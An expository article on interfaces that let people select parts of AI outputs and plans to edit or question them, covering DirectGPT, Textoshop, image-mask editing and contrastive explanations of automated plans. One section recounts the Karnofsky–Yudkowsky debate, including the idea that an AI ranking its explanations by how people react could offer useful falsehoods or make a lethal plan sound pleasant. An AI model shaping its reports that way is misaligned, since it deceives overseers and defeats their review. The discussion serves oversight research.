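# Interfaces that explain AI plans and outputs through clicking, highlighting and zooming

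## What it means to point at part of an AI system's output

Interfaces that explain an AI system's output through clicking, highlighting and zooming let a person mark one part of the output and then ask about it, check it or change it. The output may be a paragraph of text, a drawing, a line of reasoning or a plan, meaning a sequence or structure of actions the system proposes to reach a goal. The techniques come largely from research on human–computer interaction, and most are older than the AI systems that designers now apply them to. They are most relevant to agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter, because a person supervising such a long task rarely has a question about all of it.

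Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a week in Portugal. The agent proposes ten steps, and step 6 is a night in Coimbra, between Lisbon and Porto. The user had expected to travel straight through. In an ordinary chat window, she would have to describe the step, hope the system identifies the right one, and then check the rewritten plan for other changes. If the interface lets her point at parts of the plan, she can click step 6 and type "why?".

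Every interface of this type follows the same loop. (1) The system displays its output in addressable units, which are the smallest parts of a display that a user can select and the system can identify, such as words, shapes or plan steps. (2) The user selects one or more units by clicking, dragging or drawing a region. (3) The system infers what the user meant by the selection. (4) It responds by explaining the selection, showing the detail beneath it or changing something. (5) The user judges the response and either stops or selects again.

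Any of the five can go wrong on its own. If the smallest unit is a whole step, the user cannot point at the price of the room. A click on step 6 gives the system only an identifier, and a user who asks "why?" might mean why Coimbra, why one night, or why so late in the week. Failures of judgement are the hardest to notice. For example, the system might answer that the stop breaks up a long journey. This is a poor reason, because the train from Lisbon to Porto takes about three hours, but a user who has never looked at the timetable cannot tell that from the answer and may well feel better about the plan.

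In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) name the two parts of this loop where the user does the work. The gulf of execution lies between what a person wants and the commands the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system displays and what the person needs to know to tell whether she has reached her goal. They illustrate the gulf of evaluation with an operator who wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises. The meter shows only the current level, so she has to remember earlier readings and work out the rate in her head. Displaying the rate would spare her this work. A user reading a plan that lists ten stops without travel times has to do similar arithmetic.

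### Where the techniques come from

*Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) describes a room at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology where a user sat about eight feet from a wall-sized screen, wearing a position sensor on the wrist, and moved coloured shapes by speaking and pointing. The user could name everything in words, asking for the blue triangle to go to the right of the green square, or could point and say "put that there". Bolt treated the pronouns as temporary variables. When the speech recogniser picked up "that" or "there", the program read the cursor's position at that instant and filled the gap in the command with whatever it found. The user did not have to know what the thing was called, or even what it was. When the program picked out a shape, the shape briefly lost some of its colour, so the user could see that the command had reached it.

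Step 3 of the loop was easy in that room because a shape had only a form, a colour, a size and a place, and "that" could refer only to the shape. Still, *Put-that-there*, by Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen, described a version of the system that questioned the user aloud when the input was ambiguous, on the assumption that speech recognition would never be fully accurate. But with an AI-generated plan, the system may register a click perfectly and still misunderstand what the user is asking about it.

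The general style to which this room belongs got its name from Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. Shneiderman (1983), in *Direct Manipulation*, wanted to explain why a few programs, among them full-screen text editors, the spreadsheet VisiCalc and video games, delighted their users when most software met with grudging acceptance or hostility. Designers usually cite three principles from his answer:

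- The object of interest stays visible throughout.
- The user acts on it physically, or presses labelled buttons, instead of typing commands in a complex syntax.
- Operations are rapid, incremental and reversible, and the user sees their effect on the object at once.

The 1983 article also lists a fourth, that people should be able to start with a few commands and learn the rest in layers. *Instrumental Interaction* (2024) notes that Shneiderman's later books left it out.

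In the travel case, direct manipulation would mean that the plan stays on screen and the user can drag step 6 out of it, watch the total price fall, and drag the step back in. The prototype DirectGPT applies the same principles to a language model's output. Reversibility is the hardest of these principles to preserve with agents, because the user can undo changes to a proposal but not the purchase of a non-refundable ticket.

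Hutchins and colleagues added the condition that users must be able to use what the system has put on the screen as part of their next command. This condition separates a clickable plan from a chat about a plan. In their example, an analyst looks at a scatterplot whose points fall into two clusters, circles one cluster, and uses the circled points as a new set of data without having to describe them. They observe that a person in a conversation can refer to what somebody said earlier but cannot operate on it.

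None of this guarantees that people will better understand what they see, and some of the evidence is in Shneiderman's own article. He cites a finding that people took only half as long overall with full-screen editors as with line-by-line editors, but the evidence on comprehension was weaker. In a series of studies, programmers who received a detailed flowchart were no better at understanding, debugging or modifying a program than those who received only the code. In another study, a diagram helped no more than a text description of the same thing, but people who had documentation of the program's data structures consistently did better than people who had documentation of its control flow, the order in which its instructions run. Comprehension depended on what the display contained rather than on whether it was a picture. Shneiderman also warned that users may quickly grasp the analogy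 behind a graphic and then draw wrong conclusions about what they can do with it. Both points apply to diagrams of an agent's plan.

Zooming means moving between a summary and the detail beneath it. Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996) offers a rule of thumb for it, "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand", which he had found himself rediscovering in ten projects. Filtering removes items that do not interest the user. Details on demand means that the user sees an item's particulars only after selecting it, usually in a small window that opens at a click. Shneiderman also wanted interfaces to keep a history of the user's actions, so that people could undo and retrace them, and complained that most prototypes did not. The rule summarizes his experience as a designer, and he calls it only a starting point. It can fail when the display shows an AI system's work, because users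 ask for detail where the overview gives them a reason to, and they may have no reason to examine a bad step if the overview describes it in bland words.

Brushing and linking carries a selection in one display over to others. *Brushing Scatterplots* (Becker and Cleveland, 1987) describes a grid of scatterplots that covers every pair of variables in a data set. The analyst moves a rectangle, the brush, over points in one plot to highlight, label or delete them, and the effect appears simultaneously in all the others. The marks can either remain or disappear as the brush moves on. In an interface for the travel plan, selecting step 6 could similarly highlight Coimbra on a map and the room in the budget. The links between scatterplots are reliable because linked points represent the same row of the same table. A generated sentence and the source passage that supports it share no such row, so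 a system that links them after generation has to infer the match.

### A plan for a person to judge

The case for using such interfaces to oversee AI rests on the assumption that a person who can see what an AI system proposes can tell whether it is any good. Two writers argued over a version of this assumption in 2012, well before there were language-model agents to test it on. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

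Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes it can change some settings and look at another. Karnofsky describes both tools and agents as following two instructions. Both first calculate the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions would also score well. Today's agents often combine the two. One that shows its plan and waits for approval works as Karnofsky's tool until the user approves the plan, and as his agent from then on.

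He argues that users could trust the display because being believed would not help a tool of this sort maximise anything. There is therefore no reason to expect it to present its results deceptively, and people would get "transparent views" into its reasoning. He grants that it might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. In an earlier conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, he had sketched the display as a function that breaks the chosen action into parts and shows predictions for different times and conditions. This is close to a plan made of addressable units.

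Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), written for the institute, challenges that reporting function. His first example is Deep Blue, the chess computer. If it tells you to move a pawn or lose the game, the true explanation is a search tree of billions of possible move sequences whose end positions the machine has rated by a formula. His other example is a system that predicts that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. People cannot verify for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted, so they have to trust the system's answer.

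Yudkowsky thinks the obvious repair, requiring that the plan be understandable, brings new failures. A program that selects among explanations needs a standard for a good one. One possible standard is that the user ends up with accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky borrows a commenter's case in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, reads that he will certainly die soon, and kills himself. His death makes the report accurate and ends the disease at no cost. A standard based on good results for the user would reward useful falsehoods. *Tools versus agents*, an essay on the same proposal, goes further and calls the ability to summarise nearly the whole problem, since a program that scores its summaries by how people react to them could rank a lethal plan first by describing it pleasantly.

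These arguments are about imagined systems far more capable than their users, and the extreme cases depend on a program that optimises its explanations hard. The two examples about verification are more useful, and pointing helps much more with one than with the other. A chess player can select the move she would have played and ask what is wrong with it. The refutation may be four moves long, which she can check on a board, whereas she could not read Deep Blue's entire tree. Selection helps very little with the protein. A user can click any stretch of the sequence and read a paragraph about it, and still not know whether the molecule folds that way. The night in Coimbra is like the chess move, because the user can check it against a timetable.

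Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought at length about what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had made little progress in stating it precisely. He also pointed out that most software runs without human approval, as when a car changes its fuel mix, because human advice is often not worth the effort of getting it. Researchers can now use experiments to study both what approval adds and when it is worth the effort, and they have begun to count how many of an agent's errors human reviewers find.

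### What the experiments measure

An interface can improve people's understanding of an AI system or their control over it, or it can only make them feel that it has. Researchers measure objective understanding with questions that have known answers. For example, they might ask a user what the agent will do if the hotel in Coimbra is full, then compare her prediction with what happens. Self-reported understanding is the user's own rating of how well she follows. To measure control, researchers can also record whether users got the result they wanted and how many attempts they needed, or ask them how much in control they felt.

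Hutchins and colleagues give a good reason for distinguishing performance from feeling. They treat directness as a user's impression of an interface, and they quote an expert user of the text editor vi who only has to think of deleting a word and finds that his fingers have typed "dw". To him nothing could be more direct, but that feeling comes from practice, because the command is as arbitrary as it was on his first day.

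The central measure for oversight is the error-detection rate, the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer recognises as faulty. False alarms, correct outputs that the reviewer judges faulty, must be counted too, because an interface that only made people more suspicious would also raise the detection rate. Suppose a reviewer sees ten faulty plans and ten sound ones, and flags eight of the faulty ones, a detection rate of 80%. If she also flags one of the sound plans, she can evidently tell good from bad, but if she flags seven of them, she is mostly just suspicious.

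Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. It usually accompanies a missed error, but a user who notices a problem in step 6 of a plan and approves the plan anyway has also overrelied. Confidence is how sure a person is of their own judgement, and it means little unless compared with their accuracy. An explanation that raises confidence without changing accuracy has probably made oversight worse, because a reviewer who feels sure has less reason to check again.

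To compare studies that use different tests, researchers often report Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a slight correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher group then outscores about 69% of the lower group.

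## Turning a selection into an instruction the model can act on

When a user clicks a word in a generated story, the interface detects which word was clicked. A language model that accepts only text can't receive the click directly, so the interface has to describe the selection in words. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that does this in two ways and includes the prompts the prototype sends.

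DirectGPT is a layer on top of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for editing prose, program code and simple drawings. The current version of the work stays at a fixed place on the screen instead of scrolling away in a conversation. A user can click an object and type an instruction that applies only to it, or drag the object into the prompt and use it there like a word. Of the two, only clicking lets the interface guarantee that the rest of the work stays unchanged.

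### Rewriting only the selected part

One of the paper's examples uses a paragraph of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The user selects "a White Rabbit" and types "add description of its tail". DirectGPT then assembles a prompt from these pieces:

1. The whole paragraph, with the selected words cut out and a placeholder, the word "blank" in angle brackets, where they stood.
2. The words it cut out, labelled as the content of the blank.
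3. The user's instruction.
4. A request to rewrite the blank by following the instruction.

The prompt ends with the blank's label and a colon, so the natural continuation is only the new phrase. In the example, the model returns "a White Rabbit with a fluffy, cotton-like tail", and DirectGPT inserts it into the paragraph.

The model needs the paragraph as context to write something that fits, but the interface requests only new text for the selection. Even if the model follows instructions badly, it cannot change a word outside the selection. Masson and colleagues call the outcome deterministic, which is true of where the change happens, but the wording can still vary between attempts.

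Changing only the selected text can make it clash with the words around it, as their own example also shows. In the book, the words after the rabbit are "with pink eyes ran close by her", so the edited sentence describes a rabbit with a fluffy, cotton-like tail with pink eyes. A human editor would have moved the mention of pink eyes, but it was outside the selection. Similarly, changing only "she" to "they" leaves the verb singular, and removing the night in Coimbra from a plan leaves a train ticket from Coimbra to Porto.

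### Giving each object a name

Other instructions relate several objects to each other, and the user gives these by dragging the objects into the prompt. Suppose she wants to replace "hot" and "suddenly" with synonyms. Copying the two words into the prompt would be ambiguous if either occurred twice in the passage. DirectGPT therefore sends the entire passage with delimiters, which mark where a piece of text begins and ends. "Hot" becomes `0]hot0]` and "suddenly" becomes `1]suddenly1]`. DirectGPT asks the model to replace the text between each pair of delimiters with synonyms and keep the rest identical.

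Language models process text in tokens, chunks that are often shorter than a word. The marks look odd so that they don't fuse with the neighbouring word, which would make them useless. In trials by Masson and colleagues, this style worked slightly better than the tags programmers normally use.

DirectGPT uses another method for drawings, which it handles as SVG, a format that describes a picture in code. Delimiters can't always enclose the code for one element, because that code may be split across several places, so the interface gives every element a unique id. If the user types "draw a line between this and that" and drops a circle onto each pronoun, the model receives the drawing's code and a request for a line between the element with id "c0" and the element with id "c1". The code places the centre of c0 at 133 across and 33 down, and that of c1 at 151 across and 20 down, so the model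 can work out where the line goes. The user doesn't see the code or the ids, only her prompt with a small picture of each circle in place of the pronoun.

This works like Bolt's "put that there", but with a mouse, and the paper uses the same phrase as an example. Bolt's program carried out the command itself, but DirectGPT sends it to a model that rewrites the whole passage or drawing. The model is asked to keep everything outside the selection identical, but it may not do so.

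Both methods separate the object from the action, which makes the action reusable. After a user selects a word and types "synonym", DirectGPT adds a "synonym" button to a toolbar. She can then press the button and click other words to apply the same instruction to them. An instruction to draw a line from one point to another becomes a button with two gaps, which the user fills by clicking two points.

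### What the DirectGPT experiment found

Masson and colleagues recruited 12 people at their own institution, aged 20 to 34, who all had experience with programming and ChatGPT. Each participant used both DirectGPT and a replica of ChatGPT that ran on the same model, GPT-3.5. Half started with DirectGPT and half with the replica. With each interface, participants did four tasks on a literary text, four on a short JavaScript function and four on a drawing of a flower or a smiley face, for a total of 288 tasks across all participants. Three of every four tasks required local changes, such as finding synonyms for five marked words or colouring three shapes. The fourth required a global change, such as putting a whole passage into the future tense. Participants had three minutes for each task and could see the target or the marked passages throughout.

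Tasks took a mean of 56 seconds with DirectGPT and 1 minute 57 seconds with the chat interface. Participants needed 1.90 prompts instead of 3.67, and wrote 5.83 words per prompt instead of 19.98. They reached the time limit in 8% of trials with DirectGPT and 35% with chat. Part of the difference in task time came from shorter waits for the model, but excluding waiting time, the means were still 47 seconds and 1 minute 33 seconds.

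After each task, participants rated how close they had come to the target on a five-point scale. The average was 4.84 with DirectGPT and 3.89 with chat, but the gain depended heavily on what they were editing:

| DirectGPT compared with chat | Text | Drawings | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in closeness to target (points out of 5) | 1.58 | 1.17 | 0.10 |
| Time saved per task | 1 min 18 s | 34 s | 27 s |
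| Fewer prompts per task | 2.33 | 1.88 | 1.10 |
| Fewer words per prompt | 38.0 | 3.2 | 10.7 |

(The times in the table seem to leave out the waiting, since they average 46 seconds.)

For code, the 95% confidence interval of the gain in closeness ran from −0.13 to 0.66, so there may have been no gain. The participants' comments suggest that code was already easy to refer to in chat because it has names and an order. One participant had told the chat model to change the first inner loop. Another found code easy to navigate but described having to talk about prose in "paragraphs and sentences and occurrences of words" as horrible. There was also little room for improvement, since the reported averages imply that participants already rated their code at about 4.4 or higher in the chat interface.

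Pointing therefore seems to help most with things that are hard to name. Clicking a numbered step in a plan may save little, because "step 6" is as easy to type as "the first inner loop". Clicking could save more when the user means a detail inside the step that has no number.

Participants rated closeness themselves, and several said they could not properly check what the chat model had done. One called verifying that it had changed only the right thing "basically impossible". Anyone who missed a stray change would have rated the chat model's result too highly, so the ratings may understate DirectGPT's advantage. But the tasks favoured DirectGPT, since three-quarters of them were local edits of the kind it was built for. Participants did the global tasks by typing, without selecting anything. The experiment is also mainly evidence about localised rewriting, since 68% of the prompts in DirectGPT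 applied to a selection and only 14% contained a dragged-in object. Nine of the 12 participants named localising among the most useful features, and two named dragging.

The largest reason for caution is the model, GPT-3.5, which often misunderstood plain requests. When participants asked it to remove the smiley face's nose, it would often remove the eyes as well, and Masson and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes hurt the chat interface more. OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-3.5, and the code samples in its *Image generation* guide now call GPT-6 Astra. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, which would narrow the gap between the interfaces but might not close it. In older experiments that Masson and colleagues cite, a hidden person played the computer, and people still preferred pointing and speaking together, especially for objects that were hard to describe.

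### Later studies with newer models

Masson, Kim and Chevalier (2024) tested a successor, *Textoshop*, on the newer model GPT-4o. Textoshop is a text editor that borrows its tools from drawing software. For instance, a user can drag the right edge of a selected passage to shorten or lengthen it, and the interface converts the distance into a target length. GPT-4o was unreliable at hitting a requested number of words, so the program splits the passage into sentences, asks the model to resize each one, and repeats the request eight times with slightly different word counts. It then tries every combination of the results and keeps the one closest to the target length. When the user shrinks a sentence and stretches it again, the program starts from the original wording so that the sentence does not gradually lose its meaning.

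Textoshop can also correct a verb that no longer agrees with an edited subject. Most of its edits change only the selection, but its pluralising tool may change the rest of the sentence to match. Pluralising "She" in "She was tired of sitting on her own" gives "They were tired of sitting on their own". Because text outside the selection can change, the interface animates each edit for about a second, with deleted characters in red and new ones in green.

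Twelve frequent writers tried both Textoshop and a conventional editor with a replica of ChatGPT beside it. They could add any other software, though only one did. They took 2 minutes 23 seconds per task with Textoshop and 3 minutes 19 seconds with the conventional setup, and rated their success at 4.6 and 3.9 out of 5 respectively. On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored out of 100, Textoshop received 90 and the conventional setup 69. Textoshop saved nearly a minute and a half on fitting text to a given space, but only 13 seconds on sorting and merging fragments of a story. Four participants preferred the conventional setup for exploring variations of a text.

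So an advantage remained with a better model. The relative time saving was smaller, about 28% compared with 52% for DirectGPT, but the tasks were different, so the newer model may not be the cause. This is also not an independent replication, since Damien Masson led both projects and each team designed tasks around its own interface's features.

*Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) had participants make maps both with cartokit, a map editor, and by typing requests to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Those who used cartokit first often divided their later Copilot requests the way the editor divides the task, naming layer types and ways of classifying data. One asked for graduated symbols sized by a particular column of the data, which takes a few clicks and menu choices in cartokit. The study's hypothesis is that a visible interface shows people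 what is possible and so gives them a language for it. This would fit the DirectGPT result for code, where participants already had such a language.

Other recent systems help users specify the change they want rather than the object to be changed. *DimSteer* (2026) describes Malleable Prompting, which turns a user's typed preferences into sliders and menus. The paper also presents its own sliders for writing style, which adjust the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it writes) without rewriting the prompt. Users can show where they want a change by selecting something, and they can use a slider to set how much to change, which is often harder to put into words.

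### Selecting parts of web pages and images

A click can identify an object on a web page as exactly as it does in an SVG drawing, because the browser builds the page from HTML code, in which each heading, button or picture is a separate element. Stylette, a research system that Masson and colleagues consider arguably the closest to DirectGPT, lets a user select an element and say aloud what should change. It then suggests which of the element's visual properties to modify.

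Drawbridge, a Chrome extension, passes the selection to a coding agent instead. According to the technology site Geeky Gadgets, the user marks an element and writes a comment, and the extension saves these as a task with the element's HTML, a screenshot and the boundaries of the marked region. The agent then works from the task file. The user can approve tasks one at a time or in groups, or let the agent carry them all out unsupervised. Geeky Gadgets claims that this reduces errors but reports no test of it.

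Many sites generate their HTML from templates, so an agent that receives a piece of HTML from the browser still has to find the code that produced it. One template may produce every button on the site. If a user selects one button and asks for it to be red, all of them can turn red, even though the user clicked the right button and the agent found the right file.

A photograph or generated picture consists only of pixels, so the interface has to send a region rather than an element. The usual method is a mask, a second image of the same size that marks the area to edit. According to OpenAI's API reference, fully transparent areas of the mask show where the model should make changes. The company's newer GPT Image 2.5 models also accept "markup", a transparent layer the developer places over the picture to guide the edit. A request can contain a mask or markup, but not both.

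A mask does not necessarily work like the blank in DirectGPT's paragraph. In *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user says that the model gpt-image-1 redraws the whole picture and tries to keep the unmasked part close to the original. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the thread, says that the model treats the mask as guidance and may not follow its exact shape. OpenAI's support staff, quoted in *Image editing / inpainting with a mask for gpt-image-1 replaces the entire image*, called this a known limitation and said that masks worked as expected with the older DALL-E 2, though image quality was lower. A reply in *Gpt-image-1 problems with mask edits* says that the model handles masks in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and that edits can spill into nearby areas. It also tells developers to use transparency to mark the areas they want to keep,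 the opposite of what OpenAI's reference says.

These reports concern a model that OpenAI has since replaced. OpenAI now recommends GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst for work where editing precision matters most, but its *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* still tells developers who switch to the new models to check results for unwanted changes and to repeat requests to see how consistent the results are. A developer who needs certainty can use the same method as DirectGPT. The *mask editing* guide from APIYI, a company that resells access to such models, recommends pasting the original pixels back over the model's version when the rest of the picture must be preserved. The guide also advises making the mask slightly larger than the object and including its shadow and reflection. Otherwise, someone could remove a cup from a table but leave its shadow.

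Adobe has brought this kind of selection into ChatGPT. In Adobe's *Edit with Photoshop in ChatGPT* (2025), users change a cover letter by highlighting the text in the PDF and choosing an editing command, which opens a sidebar. An update at the end of September 2026 extended this to pictures. According to La Nación's *Adobe suma un editor interactivo para imágenes y PDF dentro de ChatGPT* (2026), users can select part of an image or brush over an object, then type what should happen to it. They can also change an object's colour with controls for hue, saturation and contrast. Edits remain in the conversation's context as users move between the editor and the chat, and they can highlight passages of a PDF to give the chatbot context for further questions. No Film School's *Adobe Announces More Interactive Editing Controls Are Coming for its Plugin* (2026) quotes OpenAI's product lead for the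 ChatGPT ecosystem, who presents this as moving naturally between describing a change and making it oneself. These product descriptions do not establish that people edit better with the tool.

### Where selection fails

Describing a selection in words is sometimes faster than clicking. Typing "all red circles" takes a second or two, while clicking forty circles takes much longer and makes mistakes more likely. The DirectGPT paper proposes an interface that recognises "red circles" as the user types and highlights the matching shapes, so that she can add or remove a few by hand before running the command. As models improve, users also have less need to point at things that are easy to describe. According to APIYI's guide, a user who wants gpt-image-2 to replace one particular cup with flowers can usually describe where the cup is instead of making a mask.

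The interface can also draw attention to the wrong thing. While DirectGPT waits for the model, it makes the objects in the prompt pulse so that the user can stop the command if she has selected the wrong ones. But if she types "turn all circles blue except" and drags in one circle, the circle that pulses is the one she selected, which is the only one that should stay the same. Masson and colleagues suggest asking the model to list the elements it is going to modify and highlighting those instead. That would be more useful, but the highlight would then depend on the model's prediction of its own edit, so users could no longer assume it was right.

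DirectGPT shows the new version without explaining the change. This did little harm in the experiment, where the instructions were simple and participants knew what result they wanted. For other uses, the paper suggests a second prompt field where users could ask about a selection instead of editing it.

The experiments do not show whether selection would help with such questions, because they tested control over editing, not understanding of the system. DirectGPT's users agreed more strongly that the effect of their actions was clear, by 1.67 points out of 5, but this rating measures how easily they could see an edit. Neither study asked people to predict what the model would do next. DirectGPT's guarantee also did not cover the selected words, which the model rewrites. A user can replace a word in two clicks and be certain that nothing else has changed without knowing why the model chose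 the new word.

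## Selecting a step in a plan and asking why it is there

When a user clicks a step in a plan, a system can show why it is there by producing a second plan without it and showing what happens. This can be done with automated planners, which are programs that take an explicit description of the available actions and search for a sequence of them that reaches a goal. Engineers use these programs for jobs like drilling oil wells and steering underwater robots.

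### What a planner works from

Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021), in *VizXP*, define a classical planning problem by four things:

- A set of facts F, each true or false at any moment, such as "Tom is at shelf 6".
- A set of actions A. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false.
- An initial state I, the facts that are true at the start.
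- A goal G, the facts that must be true at the end.

A plan is then a sequence of actions that leads from I to G, with each action's preconditions true when it is carried out. In this simplest version, the cost of a plan is the number of its actions, and an optimal plan has the lowest possible cost. Planners for practical problems also handle durations, quantities such as fuel, and other measures of cost, usually the total time. With quantities, the problem is undecidable in general, meaning no program can determine in every case whether a plan exists.

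A finished plan lists what to do and when, but not why, so a program that explains a step has to compute the reason for it.

### How a question becomes a second plan

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, treat "why A?" as an incomplete question. They retell a story in which the bank robber Willie Sutton says he robs banks because that is where the money is. His answer explains why he robs banks rather than something else, but not why he robs at all. Asking "why A rather than B?" specifies the comparison the user has in mind. A contrastive explanation answers that question by comparing the plan with an alternative that contains what the user expected.

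Their program works as follows:

1. The user picks a type of question from a menu and fills in the action it concerns.
2. The program turns the question into a constraint on plans, for example that Tom never drives from shelf 1 to shelf 2.
3. It compiles the constraint into the planning model, which gives a restricted model.
4. The original planner solves the restricted model, and a separate validation program checks the result against the original one.
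5. The interface shows the two plans side by side with their costs. Unchanged actions are blue, added ones yellow, removed ones red, and those that have moved to another time green.
6. The user stops or asks another question, about either plan.

The third step takes a trick, because the standard planning languages have no way to state directly that a plan must leave out some action. To forbid an action a, the program invents a fact, not_done_a, and changes the model like this:

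- F′ = F ∪ {not_done_a}
- I′ = I ∪ {not_done_a}
- G′ = G ∪ {not_done_a}
- The effects of a now include making not_done_a false.

To keep action A out of a plan, the program invents a fact that is true at the start and must be true at the end. A makes this fact false and no action can restore it, so any plan that contains A misses the goal. To force A into the plan, the program invents a fact that only A makes true and adds it to the goal. To put B before A, it adds a fact that only B makes true to A's preconditions.

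These changes only rule plans out, so every plan for the restricted model also works in the original model. The user therefore sees only alternatives that the planner could have proposed for the original. She also gets her answer from the planner and model she already relies on, which matters where someone has had to verify both.

### A delivery with two robots

Krarup and colleagues use a running example of a warehouse with six shelves in a ring and two robots, Tom and Jerry. Pallet 1 has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. Driving between neighbouring shelves takes one to eight minutes, depending on the pair, and only one robot fits at a shelf. Before either robot can unload at a shelf, one of them has to set it up, which it cannot do while carrying a pallet.

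The planner's solution takes 20 minutes. Tom drives ahead, sets up shelves 6 and 1, and moves on to shelf 2. Jerry brings pallet 1 to shelf 6, picks up pallet 2 there and takes it to shelf 1. It looks wasteful that Tom stands right next to pallet 2 early on but leaves without it, and that it drives for another four minutes after setting up both shelves.

Suppose the user asks why Tom makes a seemingly pointless trip to shelf 2. With that trip forbidden, the best plan the planner finds takes 23.5 minutes. In that plan, Tom is stuck at shelf 1, blocking Jerry's delivery, so Tom turns back to fetch pallet 2 itself while Jerry waits at shelf 5. The trip to shelf 2 saves three and a half minutes by getting Tom out of Jerry's way.

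The table gives one example of each type of question and how many times people asked that type in a study described below.

| Type of question | Times asked | Example | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is A in the plan? | 75 | Why does Tom drive from shelf 1 to shelf 2? | 23.5 min |
| Why A at this point, rather than B? | 35 | Why does Tom set up shelf 6 instead of loading pallet 2? | None |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 | Why doesn't Tom load pallet 2 at shelf 6? | 23.5 min |
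| Why A before B, rather than after? | 10 | Why does Jerry unload pallet 1 before pallet 2? | 27.5 min |
| Why does A happen outside a certain period? | 6 | Why doesn't Jerry keep the unloading of pallet 2 to minutes 11–13? | 23.5 min |
| Why A at this time, rather than earlier or later? | 6 | Why does Tom set up shelf 1 at minute 8 and not at least 8 minutes later? | 27.5 min |
| Why does A not happen within a certain period? | 2 | Why doesn't Jerry unload pallet 2 in minutes 11–13? | None |

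The restricted problem in the second row has no solution. For this type of question, the program keeps the plan unchanged up to the chosen moment, inserts the user's action and plans on from there. By then Jerry is already carrying pallet 1. If Tom now loads pallet 2, both robots are carrying pallets and no shelf is ready. A robot can't unload without a prepared shelf or prepare one while carrying a pallet, so both are permanently stuck. The question in the third row is almost the same but doesn't specify when the action happens, and that problem has a solution.

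The two rows about minutes 11 to 13 are also very similar. One constraint allows Jerry to unload pallet 2 only in that period, and the planner satisfies it by assigning the delivery to Tom. The other requires Jerry to unload it then, which is impossible. A user who picks the wrong constraint from the menu gets a correct answer, but to a different question from the one she meant to ask.

### What people ask about plans

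The seven types come from a study in which 15 people without a background in planning watched animations of three plans: a family crossing a river, a parcel delivery by truck and plane, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. They wrote down every question that occurred to them. Of 168 questions, 157 were "why" questions, and 151 fitted one of the types in the table.

For two of the three animations, the instructions limited participants to questions about decisions or actions in the plan, which favours "why" questions. But 65 of the 67 questions about the first animation, where they could ask anything, were also "why" questions. The evidence that these questions were contrastive is weaker. When a participant asked only why something happened, Krarup and colleagues added "rather than not happening" themselves, and only the 35 questions in the second row named a different action. Someone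 who asks why Tom drives to shelf 2 may just want to know what the trip is for. The kind of task also affects what people ask. In Penney and colleagues' study of the computer game StarCraft, which Krarup and colleagues cite, over 70% of questions began with "what", because so much of the game is hidden from view.

### Getting the alternative the user had in mind

The same research group had started with a simpler interface that relied more on clicking. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) describes this interface, XAI-Plan. The user clicks an action in the plan to see a list of all the other actions possible at that moment, then picks one, and the program plans again. The program arranges saved plans in a tree, labels each with its cost and the swap that produced it, and compares them in a bar chart.

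The list spares her from having to name an action in the planner's vocabulary, but it does not reveal why she wants the swap. In one example, a plan delivers two packages to two towns with two trucks and takes 62 units of time. The user would like to keep a truck in reserve. She clicks "load package 1 into truck 2" and chooses truck 1 instead. Borgo and colleagues compare several ways to continue from there:

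- Plan again from the beginning, with her action forced in. The planner puts package 1 in truck 1 and moves package 2 to truck 2. The new plan still uses both trucks.
- Keep the plan up to her action and replan only what follows. Now one truck makes both deliveries, in 104 units. But the steps before the click stay as they were, including any that no longer serve a purpose. In a variant where the second driver starts far away, everything waits until he has walked to the depot, and the plan takes 186 units.
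- Replan what follows her action, then replan what comes before to fit it. In the same variant, this gives one truck, no waiting and 104 units.

The user made the same two clicks every time. She wanted a plan with one truck, and no single action expresses that. The third method works here, but Borgo and colleagues point out that it can also lose the context of a suggestion, and they leave open how to identify that context.

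*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) relies on follow-up questions instead. In its version of the warehouse, robots scan shelves rather than set them up. The user asks why Tom leaves shelf 6 without the pallet there. The planner returns a plan that meets her request literally, in which Tom loads the pallet, unloads it at once and carries on as before, taking 23.5 minutes in total. So she asks why Tom doesn't unload the pallet at its destination. In the next plan, Tom first scans shelf 1, then comes back for the pallet and delivers it, which takes 21.5 minutes in total. Each question adds a plan to a tree, and she can go back to any plan and start a new branch from it.

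This second answer contains the real reason Tom left without the pallet. A robot cannot scan while carrying, so one has to visit shelf 1 first. But the interface shows only which actions were kept, removed or added and how much the cost changed, so the user has to work out the reason from the order of the steps.

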